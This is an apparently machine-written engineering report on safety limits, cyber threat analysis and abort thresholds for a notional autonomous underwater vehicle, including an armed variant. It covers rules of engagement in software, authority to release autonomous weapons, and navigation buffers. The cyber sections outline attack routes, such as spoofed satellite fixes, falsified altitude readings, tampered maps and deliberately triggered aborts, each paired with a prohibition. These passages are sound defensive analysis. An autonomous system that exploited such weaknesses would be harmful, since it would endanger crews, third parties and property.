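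There are two better options. In an armed conflict, the proper authority can declare Country X's submarines hostile. The vehicle then has to recognize a type of vessel in a particular place, which is still difficult, but no longer has to interpret behavior. Otherwise, the engineers can drop the permission and write, "The vehicle shall not use force on the basis of hostile intent." The vehicle would instead report the contact at its next opportunity. The convoy would lose some protection, and its commander should know that before relying on the vehicle.

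### Rules of engagement in software

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a well-known version of the default ban in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" is a program that sits between a robot's decision to attack and its weapon. It uses two sets of constraints, which people write in advance from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Forbidding constraints rule out an attack, and obligating constraints call for one in a particular situation. The governor permits an attack only if both of these are true:

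1. The attack breaks no forbidding constraint.
2. At least one obligating constraint applies.

The second condition prevents the mistake with the research ship. An attack on that ship breaks none of the four prohibitions, so it would pass the first condition. But no constraint requires the attack, so the governor would block it. If someone forgot to load any constraints, the robot could not attack anything.

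Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in computer simulations of an armed, uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, based on an incident in Afghanistan, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a constraint protected the site. A further step estimated the harm to civilians and compared possible weapons. The simulation supplied the program with the facts that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. The demonstrations therefore showed that the logic works when the facts are right, but a real aircraft would have to establish those facts from its sensors.

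Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School instead checked a naval robot's whole mission. They describe a mission as a set of goals, such as searching an area or meeting another vehicle. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and the plan sets which goal comes next in each case. A plan with five goals and no loops has at most 3⁵, or 243, sequences of outcomes, so testers can check them all. In early demonstrations, a person could play the part of the vehicle by entering the result of each goal.

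The team added constraints that the robot must respect while it pursues a goal, including getting human permission before using lethal force. Software can then check, before departure, whether the plan is complete and whether the robot has the abilities its constraints require. If a mission requires the robot to tell warships from merchant ships, and the robot's description doesn't list that ability, the mission fails the check. The team worked through scenarios that included a sailor overboard, the tracking of a lifeboat, pirates who had seized a merchant ship, and decoys that protect a hospital ship.

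These checks depend on descriptions that people write. The software can detect that a required ability is missing from the list, but not that a listed ability works badly at sea. Testing every plan also covers only the order of the goals. Testers could go through all 243 sequences without trying any of the billions of conditions the vehicle might meet while searching an area.

The two approaches would work well together for the armed notional vehicle. A mission check could reject the invented rule while the vehicle is still on the pier, because none of its sensors can identify hostile intent. The governor's test could then block individual attacks during the dive. In 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed mission plans that software can read as legal instruments, which could provide a format for the authorizations.

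### Who may release an autonomous weapon

Software can enforce an authorization, but someone still has to decide which commanders may issue one. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that US policy neglects this question. He points out that Directive 3000.09 explains how to develop autonomous weapons but offers little on when to use them, and that it contains the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. His monograph, published by the US Army War College, proposes guidance with four parts:

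- **Certification:** Planners and operators would train on autonomous weapons and earn a formal qualification. One organization in each service, or one for the whole department, would be responsible for doctrine and training.
- **Authority:** The level of command that may release a weapon would depend on the weapon and the region. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
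- **Restrictions:** Policy could rule out certain targets, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. For each mission, staff would use a checklist to set routes, engagement areas, targets and the time a weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, and the department could keep a database of them like the one it uses for aviation safety.

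Deveraux warns against reserving authority at very high levels, because that would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" and limit its use. Lack of contact probably limits a submerged vehicle more than the level of command does, so moving the authority down to a battalion would help less than it would on land. A high-level commander can also release a rule before the vehicle departs. The better reason to choose a lower level is that the commander there may know more about the waters where the vehicle will operate.

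He tests the framework on three types of mission, each with a case from the past and an imagined future one:

| Mission | Past example | Future example | Suggested limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking critical targets | A Tomahawk anti-ship missile from the 1980s, which flew to an enemy ship's estimated location and searched for it by radar | Weapons that search set areas for rocket launchers or command posts | Only suspected enemy areas and set times; the weapon returns or destroys itself if it finds no target |
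| Protection | The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems | A swarm of small drones that attacks enemy drones near a unit or an important site | Separate zones for flying and attacking; an operator supervises unless the unit is in serious danger |
| Denying terrain | The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a naval mine containing a torpedo | Armed drones that wait above a road | Only armored or tracked vehicles, or convoys of at least three vehicles |

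The CAPTOR mine is the closest precedent for the armed notional vehicle. During the Cold War, it lay on the seabed, listened for submarines with passive sonar and released its torpedo when it found one, ignoring surface ships. According to Deveraux, the permission to attack depended on place and type of target, with no test of intent. Declaring a force hostile simplifies the decision in the same way, and both approaches risk an attack on a third party, such as a passing submarine from another navy. Unlike the mine, which stayed where people put it, a vehicle can carry a similar weapon into places its planners did not consider.

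Deveraux also cites the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that could search for its own ground targets. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission length increased. A vehicle that can travel 36 nautical miles between contacts raises the same concern, which is a reason to limit each authorization to its own small area rather than the whole operating area.

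The future missions are thought experiments, and some assume large advances in target recognition. They can show which decisions a commander would have to make, but not whether the weapons would stay within the limits. Deveraux argues that lawful planning by trained and certified staff satisfies the US requirement for appropriate human judgment. Others would want a person to make that judgment closer to the attack.

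His point about accountability suggests a prohibition that a program could adopt even if it rejects that argument. He notes that an autonomous weapon may attack without anyone knowing, so investigators would depend on records. For the armed vehicle, the requirement could be: "The vehicle shall not attack unless it can record the authorization it is using, the sensor data that identified the target, and the result of each check." If the recorder fails, the vehicle may not use force until the recorder works again.

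## How a cybersecurity threat assessment limits what the vehicle may trust

All the limits described so far assume that the vehicle's information is roughly right, for example that an authorization is genuine and that the border is where the stored map shows it. Faults can make this information wrong, and so can an opponent, who will look for the error that does the most damage. In a cybersecurity threat assessment, engineers look for data and commands that an opponent could falsify or block, and then limit what the vehicle may do based on them.

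### Why failure rates do not predict an attack

In the earlier fault-tree example, two independent failures had a one in 10,000 chance of happening on the same mission. That probability does not measure how often an opponent will falsify the Doppler log and the satellite receiver together, just when the vehicle is close to the border. Leveson (2020) argues more generally that safety and security are not equivalent to reliability. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, calls for assessing the effects of several weaknesses, faults and attack paths exploited at once in its cyber testing manual, *DoWM 5000.103* (2026).

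Including an attacker in the analysis can also change which accidents seem worth considering. In *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, van Lamsweerde (2004) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. An ordinary analysis might miss the possibility of several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or rate it extremely unlikely, but considering terrorists and their aims might lead to a completely different conclusion.

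Analysts can estimate the likelihood of an attack from the opponent's ability and intent and the system's weaknesses, instead of from a failure rate. Intent is hard to know, so they can assume a highly capable opponent who knows the system well. This assumption also avoids the problem Berzins raised, that hostile action becomes far more likely in war. But it makes almost every attack look likely, so severity becomes the main way to rank attacks.

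### Misuse cases

Software engineers often describe what a system is for in use cases, which are short accounts of someone using it to get something done. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl add misuse cases, which are sequences of actions that the system should not allow because they end in a loss for the owner or another stakeholder.

Analysts start with the normal uses, since a system that does nothing offers nothing to misuse. They then add likely misusers and what those people might attempt, and check which normal functions each attempt relies on. Sindre and Opdahl consider this last check important because many threats work largely through a system's normal functions. A shortened version of their template, filled in for the notional vehicle, might look like this:

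| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Misuse | Someone other than the operators moves the border stored on the vehicle |
| Normal function involved | Operators send new coordinates during a satellite exchange |
| Misuser | A state or group able to get a message to the vehicle |
| Preconditions | The vehicle accepts changes to its limits by message and does not check who sent them |
| Worst case | The vehicle enters the foreign territorial sea without its operators knowing |
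| Prevention guarantee | Nobody but the operators can change the vehicle's limits |

Removing either precondition prevents the misuse. If the vehicle accepted no changes, its operators could not warn it about a live-fire exercise, so it is better to remove the other precondition. The resulting prohibition is that the vehicle shall not change its limits because of an unauthenticated message, meaning one whose sender it has not verified. How it verifies the sender can be decided later, during design.

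A threat assessment entry has to be specific to the vehicle. "A hacker takes control" could apply to any computer and leads only to advice such as "use strong security".

*Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) compares the method to chess, in which a player anticipates the opponent's best move and blocks it. A driver locks a car, a thief finds a way around the lock, and the designer adds a second safeguard. With the autonomous vehicle, an attacker might next exploit a genuine order that is out of date. The designer would then add a second prohibition, against applying any order older than the latest one the vehicle has accepted.

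### Anti-goals

Misuse cases depend on someone thinking of the misuse. Van Lamsweerde offers a more systematic way to find it, based on "anti-goals", which are the attacker's aims. His procedure has six steps:

1. Take a security goal of the system and negate it to get a first anti-goal.
2. Ask who would benefit.
3. Ask why they would want it, which reveals larger aims and other ways to achieve them.
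4. Ask how they could achieve it, and repeat the question until each answer is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the system.
5. Work out what the attacker can observe and control.
6. Match each action to the abilities the attacker would need.

For the notional vehicle, one goal is to stay out of the foreign territorial sea, so the anti-goal is to get it in there. The neighboring state might benefit, either because it wants grounds for a protest or because it wants the vehicle and its recordings. Asking how leads to at least three weaknesses, and forbidding each one gives a prohibition:

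| How the vehicle could end up across the border | Weakness | Prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It calculates a position too far west | It relies on one source of position | The vehicle shall not act on a position that disagrees with an independent estimate |
| Its stored border is too far east | It uses a map without checking for alterations | The vehicle shall not use a map that fails an authenticity check |
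| It has a false permission to cross | It accepts messages without checking the sender | The vehicle shall not change its limits because of an unauthenticated message |

Asking what the neighboring state wants is just as useful. If it wants the vehicle itself, it does not need the vehicle to cross the border. It could force the vehicle to surface in international waters and pick it up there, and none of the three prohibitions would prevent that.

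Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues had used the underlying method, which works from a system's own goals, in more than 25 industrial projects, but had tried the version with anti-goals in only four case studies. In one, on a web shop, they found weaknesses that attackers had already exploited at a well-known music retailer. That is encouraging, though finding an unknown weakness would be stronger evidence that the method works.

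### The security version of STPA

A program that has already used STPA to find unsafe commands can reuse most of that work in STPA-Sec, a security version introduced in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013). STPA-Sec focuses on keeping the system out of vulnerable states rather than on the threats that exploit them. The losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe commands carry over from the safety analysis. The main addition is that analysts also consider deliberate causes in the loss scenarios.

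The earlier safety check can miss an altitude reading that an opponent has falsified. It added altitude to depth and rejected the reading if the total exceeded 300 meters, the greatest depth in the operating area. Suppose the vehicle is 230 meters down and 20 meters above the seabed, and an opponent makes the altitude read 60 meters. The total is 290 meters, so the reading passes, and the planner commands the same descent to the bottom as in the scenario over the hollow.

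A random error might also have passed the check, but an opponent who knows about the check will choose a value that passes. The ban on descending with an invalid altitude is still right, but the definition of "invalid" has to be broader. One option is to reject any reading that disagrees with the charted depth at that location, although the chart may be poor in an area the vehicle was sent to map. Another is to require a second sensor to agree before the vehicle descends. More generally, the vehicle shall not relax a limit based on a single sensor.

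*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes the method for leaving out security problems that do not affect safety. Stealing the vehicle's recordings, for example, would not damage the cable or the vehicle. Analysts can include some of these problems by listing stolen information as a loss at the start.

### A published case on a reconnaissance drone

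Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, included stolen information when they applied a modified version of STPA-Sec to a small uncrewed aircraft on a hypothetical reconnaissance mission. An analyst first led a discussion with two commanders who plan such missions and two of the aircraft's designers. The group agreed on what would count as success, which outcomes were unacceptable and what people would do if part of the system stopped working.

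The analysis ranked three losses. The worst was losing people or equipment because information was wrong or missing, followed by losing classified technology or knowledge, and then losses from an out-of-control aircraft. It also identified three hazards: no information, wrong information, and loss of control in an unacceptable area.

There were two main findings about where to spend effort:

- **Video:** The integrity of the video feed should have top priority, because losing the video means that the mission fails.
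- **Satellite navigation:** Losing it would compromise the mission but not necessarily end it, because inertial navigation would take over.

The second finding is about a lost signal, which is easy to notice. A false signal could be worse, because it might not trigger the aircraft's switch to inertial navigation. The notional vehicle has a similar weakness if it uses each satellite fix to correct its inertial estimate, since a false fix would then make that estimate wrong too.

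For loss of control, the worst case was an aircraft that came down in enemy territory with little damage, because the enemy could then study working equipment. A safety engineer would usually welcome such a soft landing.

The case is less useful as a source of finished prohibitions. All four constraints it lists for the reconnaissance mission are positive requirements on the human planner, such as specifying a target. Its clearest prohibition, an illustration from a strike mission, forbids a command to fire while friendly forces are in the target area. Carter and colleagues did not design a safeguard for the video or test whether their constraints would stop an attack.

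### Mission-based assessments and tabletop exercises

US military programs have to carry out mission-based cyber risk assessments, which trace how an attack on part of a system would affect its mission. According to the Department of War, five kinds of information go into one:

- a description of every way into the system, including its communications, software, suppliers and people;
- an analysis of which functions are critical to the mission or to safety;
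- an assessment of the threat;
- the available design information;
- known weaknesses.

A program can run the assessment as a tabletop exercise. In the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), a leadership team oversees two opposing teams. The operational team carries out a realistic mission on paper, and the other team tries to stop it with cyberattacks. The process has four steps, which are preparation, the exercise, analysis and reporting. The exercise doesn't need a detailed design, so a program can hold it while requirements are still easy to change.

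The opposing team considers what an opponent could attack, not what analysts believe a particular country is planning. For the notional vehicle, the team might propose adding a false closure for cable work to the map. The vehicle can miss at most 30 square nautical miles of its operating area, and the strip along the cable already takes up 20 of those. A false closure of just over 10 would therefore make the mission fail without damaging anything.

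The participants then rate each attack by likelihood and effect on a five-by-five matrix and recommend actions. An engineer must still turn these actions into prohibitions. For example, "confirm the source of map updates" might become "the vehicle shall not use a map that fails an authenticity check". The Department of War expects the exercise to find a representative set of plausible attacks, not all of them, and relies on later testing to fill gaps.

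### How limits on trust contain the harm

Fasano and Silva write that negative requirements, combined with cybersecurity analysis, can limit the impact of compromised sensors or data feeds, but they don't explain how. For the notional vehicle, three of the prohibitions above do most of the work:

- The vehicle shall not change its limits because of an unauthenticated message.
- The vehicle shall not relax a limit on the evidence of a single sensor.
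- The vehicle shall not act on a position that disagrees with an independent estimate.

The ban on changing limits by message covers every change, including those that make a limit stricter. Otherwise, an opponent could close the entire operating area and end the survey.

For sensors, the ban covers only relaxing a limit, which the vehicle must not do on one sensor's reading alone. One sensor is enough to make the vehicle more cautious, because waiting for a second could be fatal if the forward-looking sonar has detected a rock. The second sensor should also work differently from the first. The Doppler log and the forward-looking sonar, for example, both depend on sound, so the same interference might affect both.

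Suppose the vehicle surfaces one nautical mile inside the eastern edge of its area, and a false satellite fix places it eight miles west of its true position. The planner therefore calculates that nine miles of survey line remain. After seven of those miles, a little over two hours later, the vehicle enters the foreign territorial sea.

The vehicle's own estimate, based on its motion since the last fix, can prevent this. If that estimate is normally accurate to half a mile, a satellite fix eight miles away from it is a clear warning. The gap doesn't show which position is wrong, because a faulty Doppler log could have spoiled the vehicle's estimate. The vehicle should therefore not pick one. It can check each movement against both positions and make only those that would break no limit from either.

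| False information | Possible result without the prohibitions | Result with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message that moves the border east | The vehicle enters foreign waters | It keeps the old border |
| An altitude reading that is too high | It descends onto the seabed or the cable | It does not descend until a second sensor agrees |
| A satellite fix too far west | It crosses the border in a little over two hours | It moves only where both positions allow |

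In each case the vehicle may lose survey time, but it stays within its limits. Smaller errors are harder to contain, because a false fix within half a mile of the vehicle's estimate would pass the check, and several errors in the same direction could add up. Comparing measured depths with the chart would give a third position estimate, independent of satellites, at least where the seabed has recognizable features.

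The prohibitions don't work if an opponent can alter the software that applies them, so that software needs its own protection. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) cites the first reported cyberattack on an industrial safety system as evidence that an attack can invalidate the argument that a system is safe.

### When a prohibition becomes a target

A vehicle that reliably obeys its limits is predictable, so an opponent who knows what makes it abort can try to create that condition. The notional vehicle must climb to a safe depth when its altitude reading stays invalid for too long, and eventually surface for a satellite fix. An opponent who wants to capture it only has to keep the reading invalid and wait nearby while the vehicle follows its abort criterion as designed.

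Repeated aborts can also end a mission without a capture. The schedule has about two days to spare, so if each abort delays the vehicle by 12 hours, four would use up nearly all of it.

An attacker could also exploit a prohibition by altering the map. The vehicle would still obey "shall not enter the territorial sea", but it would apply the rule to the wrong area.

Van Lamsweerde's list of countermeasures includes three kinds that fit these problems. Engineers can hide a weakness from the attacker, prevent the attacker from controlling a condition the attack needs, or tolerate the attack and reduce its effects.

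If the thresholds are secret, an opponent doesn't know how long the altitude reading must be invalid before the vehicle reacts, so they have to maintain the interference for longer, at a greater risk of discovery. They might still learn the threshold by watching the vehicle's reactions or by capturing a vehicle, but changing thresholds between missions would make that knowledge less useful. Secrecy can't protect the border itself, since the neighboring state knows where it is.

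Operators can attach a digital signature to the map, the mission plan and every later change. The vehicle can check a signature without holding the secret key used to create it, so an opponent who captured the vehicle could not use it to sign false orders. A valid signature shows that the data came from someone with the key and has not been changed since. It does not show that the data was correct when signed, so planners still have to check a map before signing it. Signatures also can't protect sensor readings such as an echo from the seabed, so the vehicle also needs the rules on comparing sensors.

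A safe state shouldn't reward an opponent for triggering it. For each abort criterion, engineers can write a misuse case in which an opponent triggers it on purpose, and then consider what the opponent would gain. If the opponent would gain an intact vehicle on the surface near the border, the safe state needs to change. The vehicle could climb to 100 meters, travel west for several hours and surface at one of a few places chosen before departure. It could also encrypt its recordings so that a captor can't read them. After a false alarm, it could resume the survey once two sensors agree again, so that brief interference would delay the mission by hours instead of ending it.

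The vehicle should not ignore an abort criterion when it detects signs of an attack. If it did, an opponent could fake those signs to keep a faulty vehicle moving toward the seabed. The vehicle often can't distinguish interference from a broken sensor, so it should respond to both the same way.

Each safeguard can create something new to attack, and van Lamsweerde leaves open when the cycle of requirement, threat and countermeasure ends. Alexander considers neutralizing every threat wishful thinking that nobody can state as a requirement. For the unarmed vehicle, the cycle can reasonably stop when an opponent can probably cause nothing worse than an incomplete map. An armed variant needs a stricter standard because a deception could lead it to sink the wrong ship.

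## How distance buffers and abort thresholds are set

Two of the notional vehicle's limits still need numbers: how far from the foreign territorial sea it must turn back, and how long its altitude reading may stay invalid before it must climb. Engineers can calculate both once someone decides how much risk to accept.

### The buffer as a sum

A buffer is the distance between a forbidden boundary and the line where the vehicle must turn back. It can be written as a sum of four parts:

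buffer = (multiple × position error) + (speed × delay) + turning distance + map error

The position error is a standard error, so the actual error stays within it about two-thirds of the time. The multiple covers most of the larger errors. The delay is the time the software takes to detect the line and command a turn. The turning distance is how far the vehicle keeps moving toward the boundary while it turns.

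The notional vehicle travels about 67 kilometers between scheduled satellite contacts, but planners might allow for 100 in case a contact is late. With a one-knot current behind it, it moves at about 2 meters per second. Suppose its standard position error is 0.2 percent of the distance traveled since the last fix:

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position error | 3 × 0.2% × 100 km | 600 m |
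| Delay | 2 m/s × 10 s | 20 m |
| Turn | Turning radius | 50 m |
| Map error | Assumed | 100 m |
| **Buffer** | | **770 m** |

If the errors are normally distributed, a multiple of three means that the position error exceeds its 600-meter allowance on about one approach in 740. With a multiple of two, it would exceed its allowance on about one approach in 44.

Just after a satellite fix, the vehicle needs a buffer of only about 170 meters. Its software could increase the buffer during the dive, but a fixed 770 meters is easier to test.

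The sum leaves out deliberate interference. The earlier check on satellite fixes would miss a false fix within half a nautical mile (926 meters) of the vehicle's own position estimate. That distance is larger than the whole buffer, so in contested waters planners should probably add it as a fifth part, for a total of about 1.7 kilometers.

### What published drift figures do to the buffer

An error of 0.2 percent of the distance traveled is realistic only for a well-equipped vehicle. The best inertial systems with a Doppler log drift by as little as 0.01 percent, according to *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023). *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Endurance and Deep-Rated Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, by Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues, gives a typical figure of about 1 percent, or 0.1 percent with an expensive inertial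 system. *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) gives 3 to 4 percent for Tethys, a long-range research vehicle.

Salavasidis and his team also had data from three deep missions that the research vehicle Autosub Long Range made in the Southern Ocean in April 2017. They compared the vehicle's own position estimate with acoustic measurements from a ship. The estimate was off by 309 meters after 116 kilometers, 1,199 meters after 192 kilometers, and 1,089 meters after only 52 kilometers.

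| Source of the figure | Error as a share of distance | Buffer after 100 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best inertial systems with a Doppler log | 0.01% | 0.2 km |
| Expensive inertial system | 0.1% | 0.5 km |
| Autosub Long Range, best mission | 0.27% | 1.0 km |
| Autosub Long Range, longest mission | 0.63% | 2.0 km |
| Typical vehicle | 1% | 3.2 km |
| Autosub Long Range, worst mission | 2.1% | 6.5 km |
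| Tethys | 3–4% | 9.2–12.2 km |

These buffers are rough because some of the figures are single results, not standard errors. The error on the worst Autosub mission had two specific causes. The vehicle spent a long time too far above the seabed for its sonar to measure speed over the bottom, so its navigation system did not register the drift caused by currents. Its compass and sonar were also misaligned by 0.018 radians, or about one degree, which the team corrected for the later missions. That misalignment alone would put a vehicle 1.8 kilometers off course over 100 kilometers in a straight line.

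Navigation error depends on the route too. Jalving, Gade and colleagues (2004), in *DVL Velocity Aiding in the HUGIN 1000 Integrated Inertial Navigation System*, explain that slowly changing errors in a Doppler log build up almost steadily on a straight track but tend to cancel on a back-and-forth survey pattern. The notional vehicle may therefore navigate more accurately during its survey than on the three-day trip from the pier.

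The eastern edge of the operating area is 6 nautical miles (11.1 kilometers) from the border, which leaves room for even a 3.2-kilometer buffer. The half-mile strip on each side of the cable leaves much less room. A vehicle with a 1 percent error could release equipment at what it calculates to be the edge of the strip and still hit the cable.

To keep the buffer at 770 meters with a 1 percent error, the vehicle would need a position fix every 20 kilometers, or about every 3.7 hours. Surfacing that often would leave less time for the survey and make the vehicle easier to find. The vehicle could instead match depth readings to a seabed map. When Salavasidis and colleagues tried this on the recorded data from the three missions, the estimates agreed with the ship's measurements to within 200 meters on average. The method needs an existing map, which the notional vehicle may not have.

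### When the velocity sensor fails

If two of the Doppler log's four sound beams fail, the log can still measure height with the other two, so the vehicle doesn't need to climb. But the log can't measure the vehicle's velocity over the seabed, which requires at least three beams.

Hegrenæs, Hallingstad and Gade (2007), in *Towards Model-Aided Navigation of Underwater Vehicles*, found that an inertial system with neither position nor velocity readings quickly becomes useless. As a fallback, they use a mathematical model that calculates the vehicle's speed through the water from the action of its propeller and fins. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) uses a neural network for a similar purpose. In trials of about 15 minutes each, the network did better than the Doppler log in a strong current, but worse in two trials on another day.

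With a model of this kind, the current is often the main remaining source of uncertainty. If the standard error of the vehicle's current estimate is 0.2 meters per second, its position error grows by 720 meters per hour. Multiplying that error by three makes the buffer grow by 2,160 meters per hour, compared with about 32 meters per hour when the log works.

Now suppose the beams fail as the vehicle starts a survey line north along the eastern edge of its area, 11.1 kilometers from the border:

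| Time since the failure | Buffer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 hours | 770 m |
| 1 hour | 2,930 m |
| 2 hours | 5,090 m |
| 3 hours | 7,250 m |
| 4 hours | 9,410 m |
| 4 hours 47 minutes | 11,100 m |

The line takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to complete, so the vehicle has to turn west before finishing it. The vehicle then regains some margin, because it moves away from the border at about 5.4 kilometers per hour while the buffer grows by 2.2 kilometers per hour.

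If the standard error of the current were 0.5 meters per second, the buffer would grow as fast as the vehicle could retreat. Only a new position fix would help, so a vehicle with a poor estimate of the current should surface early.

### Protection levels and alert limits

Aircraft that navigate by satellite have a similar problem, because a pilot in cloud can't see how wrong the displayed position is. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a bound that the true position error should almost never exceed. Aviation standards set an alert limit, the largest error allowed, for each phase of flight. The horizontal limit is 556 meters for a basic approach to an airport and 40 meters for an approach with precise vertical guidance.

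When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver warns the crew, who must stop relying on it for that phase. The actual error may still be small, but the receiver can no longer confirm this.

For the notional vehicle, the protection level after 100 kilometers is 600 meters. The alert limit is the distance to the boundary minus the other parts of the buffer. This is the same comparison as before in a different form, but it shows that one sensor failure can end different activities at different times:

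- **Surveying along the eastern edge:** The alert limit is about 10.9 kilometers, and the protection level reaches it after 4 hours and 47 minutes.
- **Releasing equipment at the edge of the cable strip:** The alert limit is 826 meters, which is half a nautical mile less 100 meters for map error. The protection level reaches it after about six minutes.

An abort criterion should therefore specify the activity it ends. "Abort if navigation degrades" would either stop the survey hours too early or allow the vehicle to release equipment that might hit the cable.

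Aviation's bound is much stricter than the vehicle's. In en-route flight, the standards allow about one chance in 10 million per hour that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning. If errors are normally distributed, that takes a protection level of more than five standard deviations. An underwater program could use the same multiple but would have trouble proving the same probability with data from a few missions. An undetected misalignment would also make the calculated protection level too small.

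### When an abort is worth its cost

Position error grows fairly predictably, but many sensor faults are hard for the vehicle to detect with certainty. If it aborts because of a harmless fault, it wastes survey time, at a cost of C_abort, and if it continues with a dangerous one, it may be lost, at a cost of C_loss.

Let p be the probability that the fault is dangerous, meaning that the vehicle will be lost if it continues. The expected costs are:

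- **Aborting:** (1 − p) × C_abort
- **Continuing:** p × C_loss

The vehicle should abort when continuing has the higher expected cost, so when p × C_loss > (1 − p) × C_abort. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

abort when p > C_abort / (C_abort + C_loss)

If a needless abort costs $100,000 and losing the vehicle costs $5 million, the abort threshold is a 1/51, or about 2 percent, probability of loss. Among faults at that threshold, the vehicle would abort needlessly 50 times for every loss it avoided. Many needless aborts are therefore not enough to show that the threshold is wrong.

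How bad a loss is compared with an abort can change during a mission. If war breaks out and an adversary could learn a great deal from a captured vehicle, a loss might be 500 times as bad as an abort, which would lower the threshold to 0.2 percent. Aborts also do more harm as the mission uses up its two spare days. If a needless abort became a tenth as bad as a loss, the threshold would rise to 9 percent. A commander who doesn't want the vehicle to take more risks when it is behind schedule can fix the threshold before departure.

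The formula assumes that aborting to the safe state carries no risk. If an abort had a 1 percent chance of losing the vehicle, the threshold in the original example would rise from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

### Guarding against false alarms

One bad reading is rarely enough evidence to abort. Suppose the Doppler log gives one altitude reading per second and fails permanently on one mission in 100. Suppose also that a healthy log gives a bad reading 1 percent of the time. Over 30 days, it would produce:

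| Bad readings in a row | False alarms per mission | Chance that the log has really failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 26,000 | Less than 0.0001% |
| 2 | About 260 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.026 | 28% |

If every permanent failure is dangerous, a 2 percent threshold means that the vehicle should continue after three bad readings and abort after four.

The table is optimistic because it treats bad readings as independent. A steep slope can hide the echo for many seconds, so a healthy log would give four bad readings in a row more often than the table shows. The vehicle should therefore wait longer than four seconds, but the slope of the seabed limits how long. If the seabed rises one meter for every two meters traveled, the vehicle's height above it drops from the survey height of 40 meters to the minimum of 20 in about 27 seconds. A time limit of 20 seconds would leave about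 seven seconds to start climbing. On the earlier slope of one in 20, the same loss of height would take more than four minutes.

A sensor that keeps failing and recovering could make the vehicle repeatedly stop and restart its survey. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for resuming than for continuing. For example, the vehicle could stop after 20 seconds without a valid altitude and resume only after 60 seconds of valid readings.

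### Abort practice in research vehicles

Benjamin's *The OpRegionV24 Behavior* describes boundary software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for marine vehicles. Benjamin's March 2026 course slides still listed it. Operators draw up to three nested areas: a core where the vehicle should work, a "save" area that adds some tolerance, and a "halt" area that is the final boundary.

| Condition | Response |
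| --- | --- |
| Outside the save area | Steer back, at 1 meter per second by default |
| Outside the halt area for 0.5 seconds | Stop |
| Deeper than the maximum depth | Stop |
| Below the minimum height above the seabed | Stop |
| Past the maximum mission time | Stop |

The software has the half-second wait because false navigation fixes were fairly common in its early years. After a stop, an operator can reset the software if it seems safe to continue, but a submerged vehicle out of contact would need another way to recover. In the sample settings, the save area extends 5 meters beyond the core and the halt area 10 to 15. These distances can suit a surface vessel with continuous satellite navigation, but would be far too short for the notional vehicle after hours under water.

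The software can also run inside a second set of limits from the vehicle's manufacturer. Operators can make their own limits slightly stricter than the manufacturer's, so that the mission software can make a last attempt to correct the course before the manufacturer's system stops the vehicle. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) mission script *Engineering/tritoncam_hockey_stop.tl* similarly sets a fixed depth range. An adaptive planner can choose a depth within that range but can't change the range. The script also has a two-hour time limit.

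Aborts are common enough that planners of long missions have to allow for them. *Reliability Case Notes No. 8. Risk and reliability analysis of Autosub 6000* (Brito, 2015) reports that 8 of the British research vehicle's 68 missions between 2007 and 2012 ended early. Aborts were 92 percent more likely on dives below 3,000 meters, and new technology roughly tripled the failure rate. Satellite receiver and battery failures were the most frequent, though engineers later corrected the design errors that caused them.

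Brito put Autosub 6000's reliability at 0.7 for a 60-kilometer mission. The notional survey lines total about 2,800 kilometers. If the failure rate stayed constant, a vehicle with that reliability would have about one chance in 15 million of finishing them without a failure. Even with a reliability of 0.99 per 60 kilometers, the chance would be 63 percent. Autosub 6000 did not make month-long surveys, so it is unfair to judge a newer long-range vehicle by its reliability, but these figures are another reason to let the notional vehicle resume its mission after some aborts.

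These statistics can't show whether a 2 percent threshold is right, because they don't separate needless aborts from those that prevented a loss. A program could record that distinction after each mission. Until it has enough cases, it could ask experienced operators to estimate the chance of loss for each type of fault.

### Containment rules for European drones

European drone regulators start from the harm they are willing to accept and work back to the containment a flight needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its current method, SORA 2.5, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method covers flights that need individual authorization but not full aircraft certification. EASA (2025) adopted SORA 2.5 on September 15, 2025, and kept the previous edition in force alongside it.

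The targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. Where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, the collision target is one per billion flight hours.

An operator divides the surroundings of a flight into four zones:

- **Flight geography:** where the drone normally flies.
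- **Contingency volume:** a margin around it, sized to allow for system and operational errors. A drone that enters it must return or land safely.
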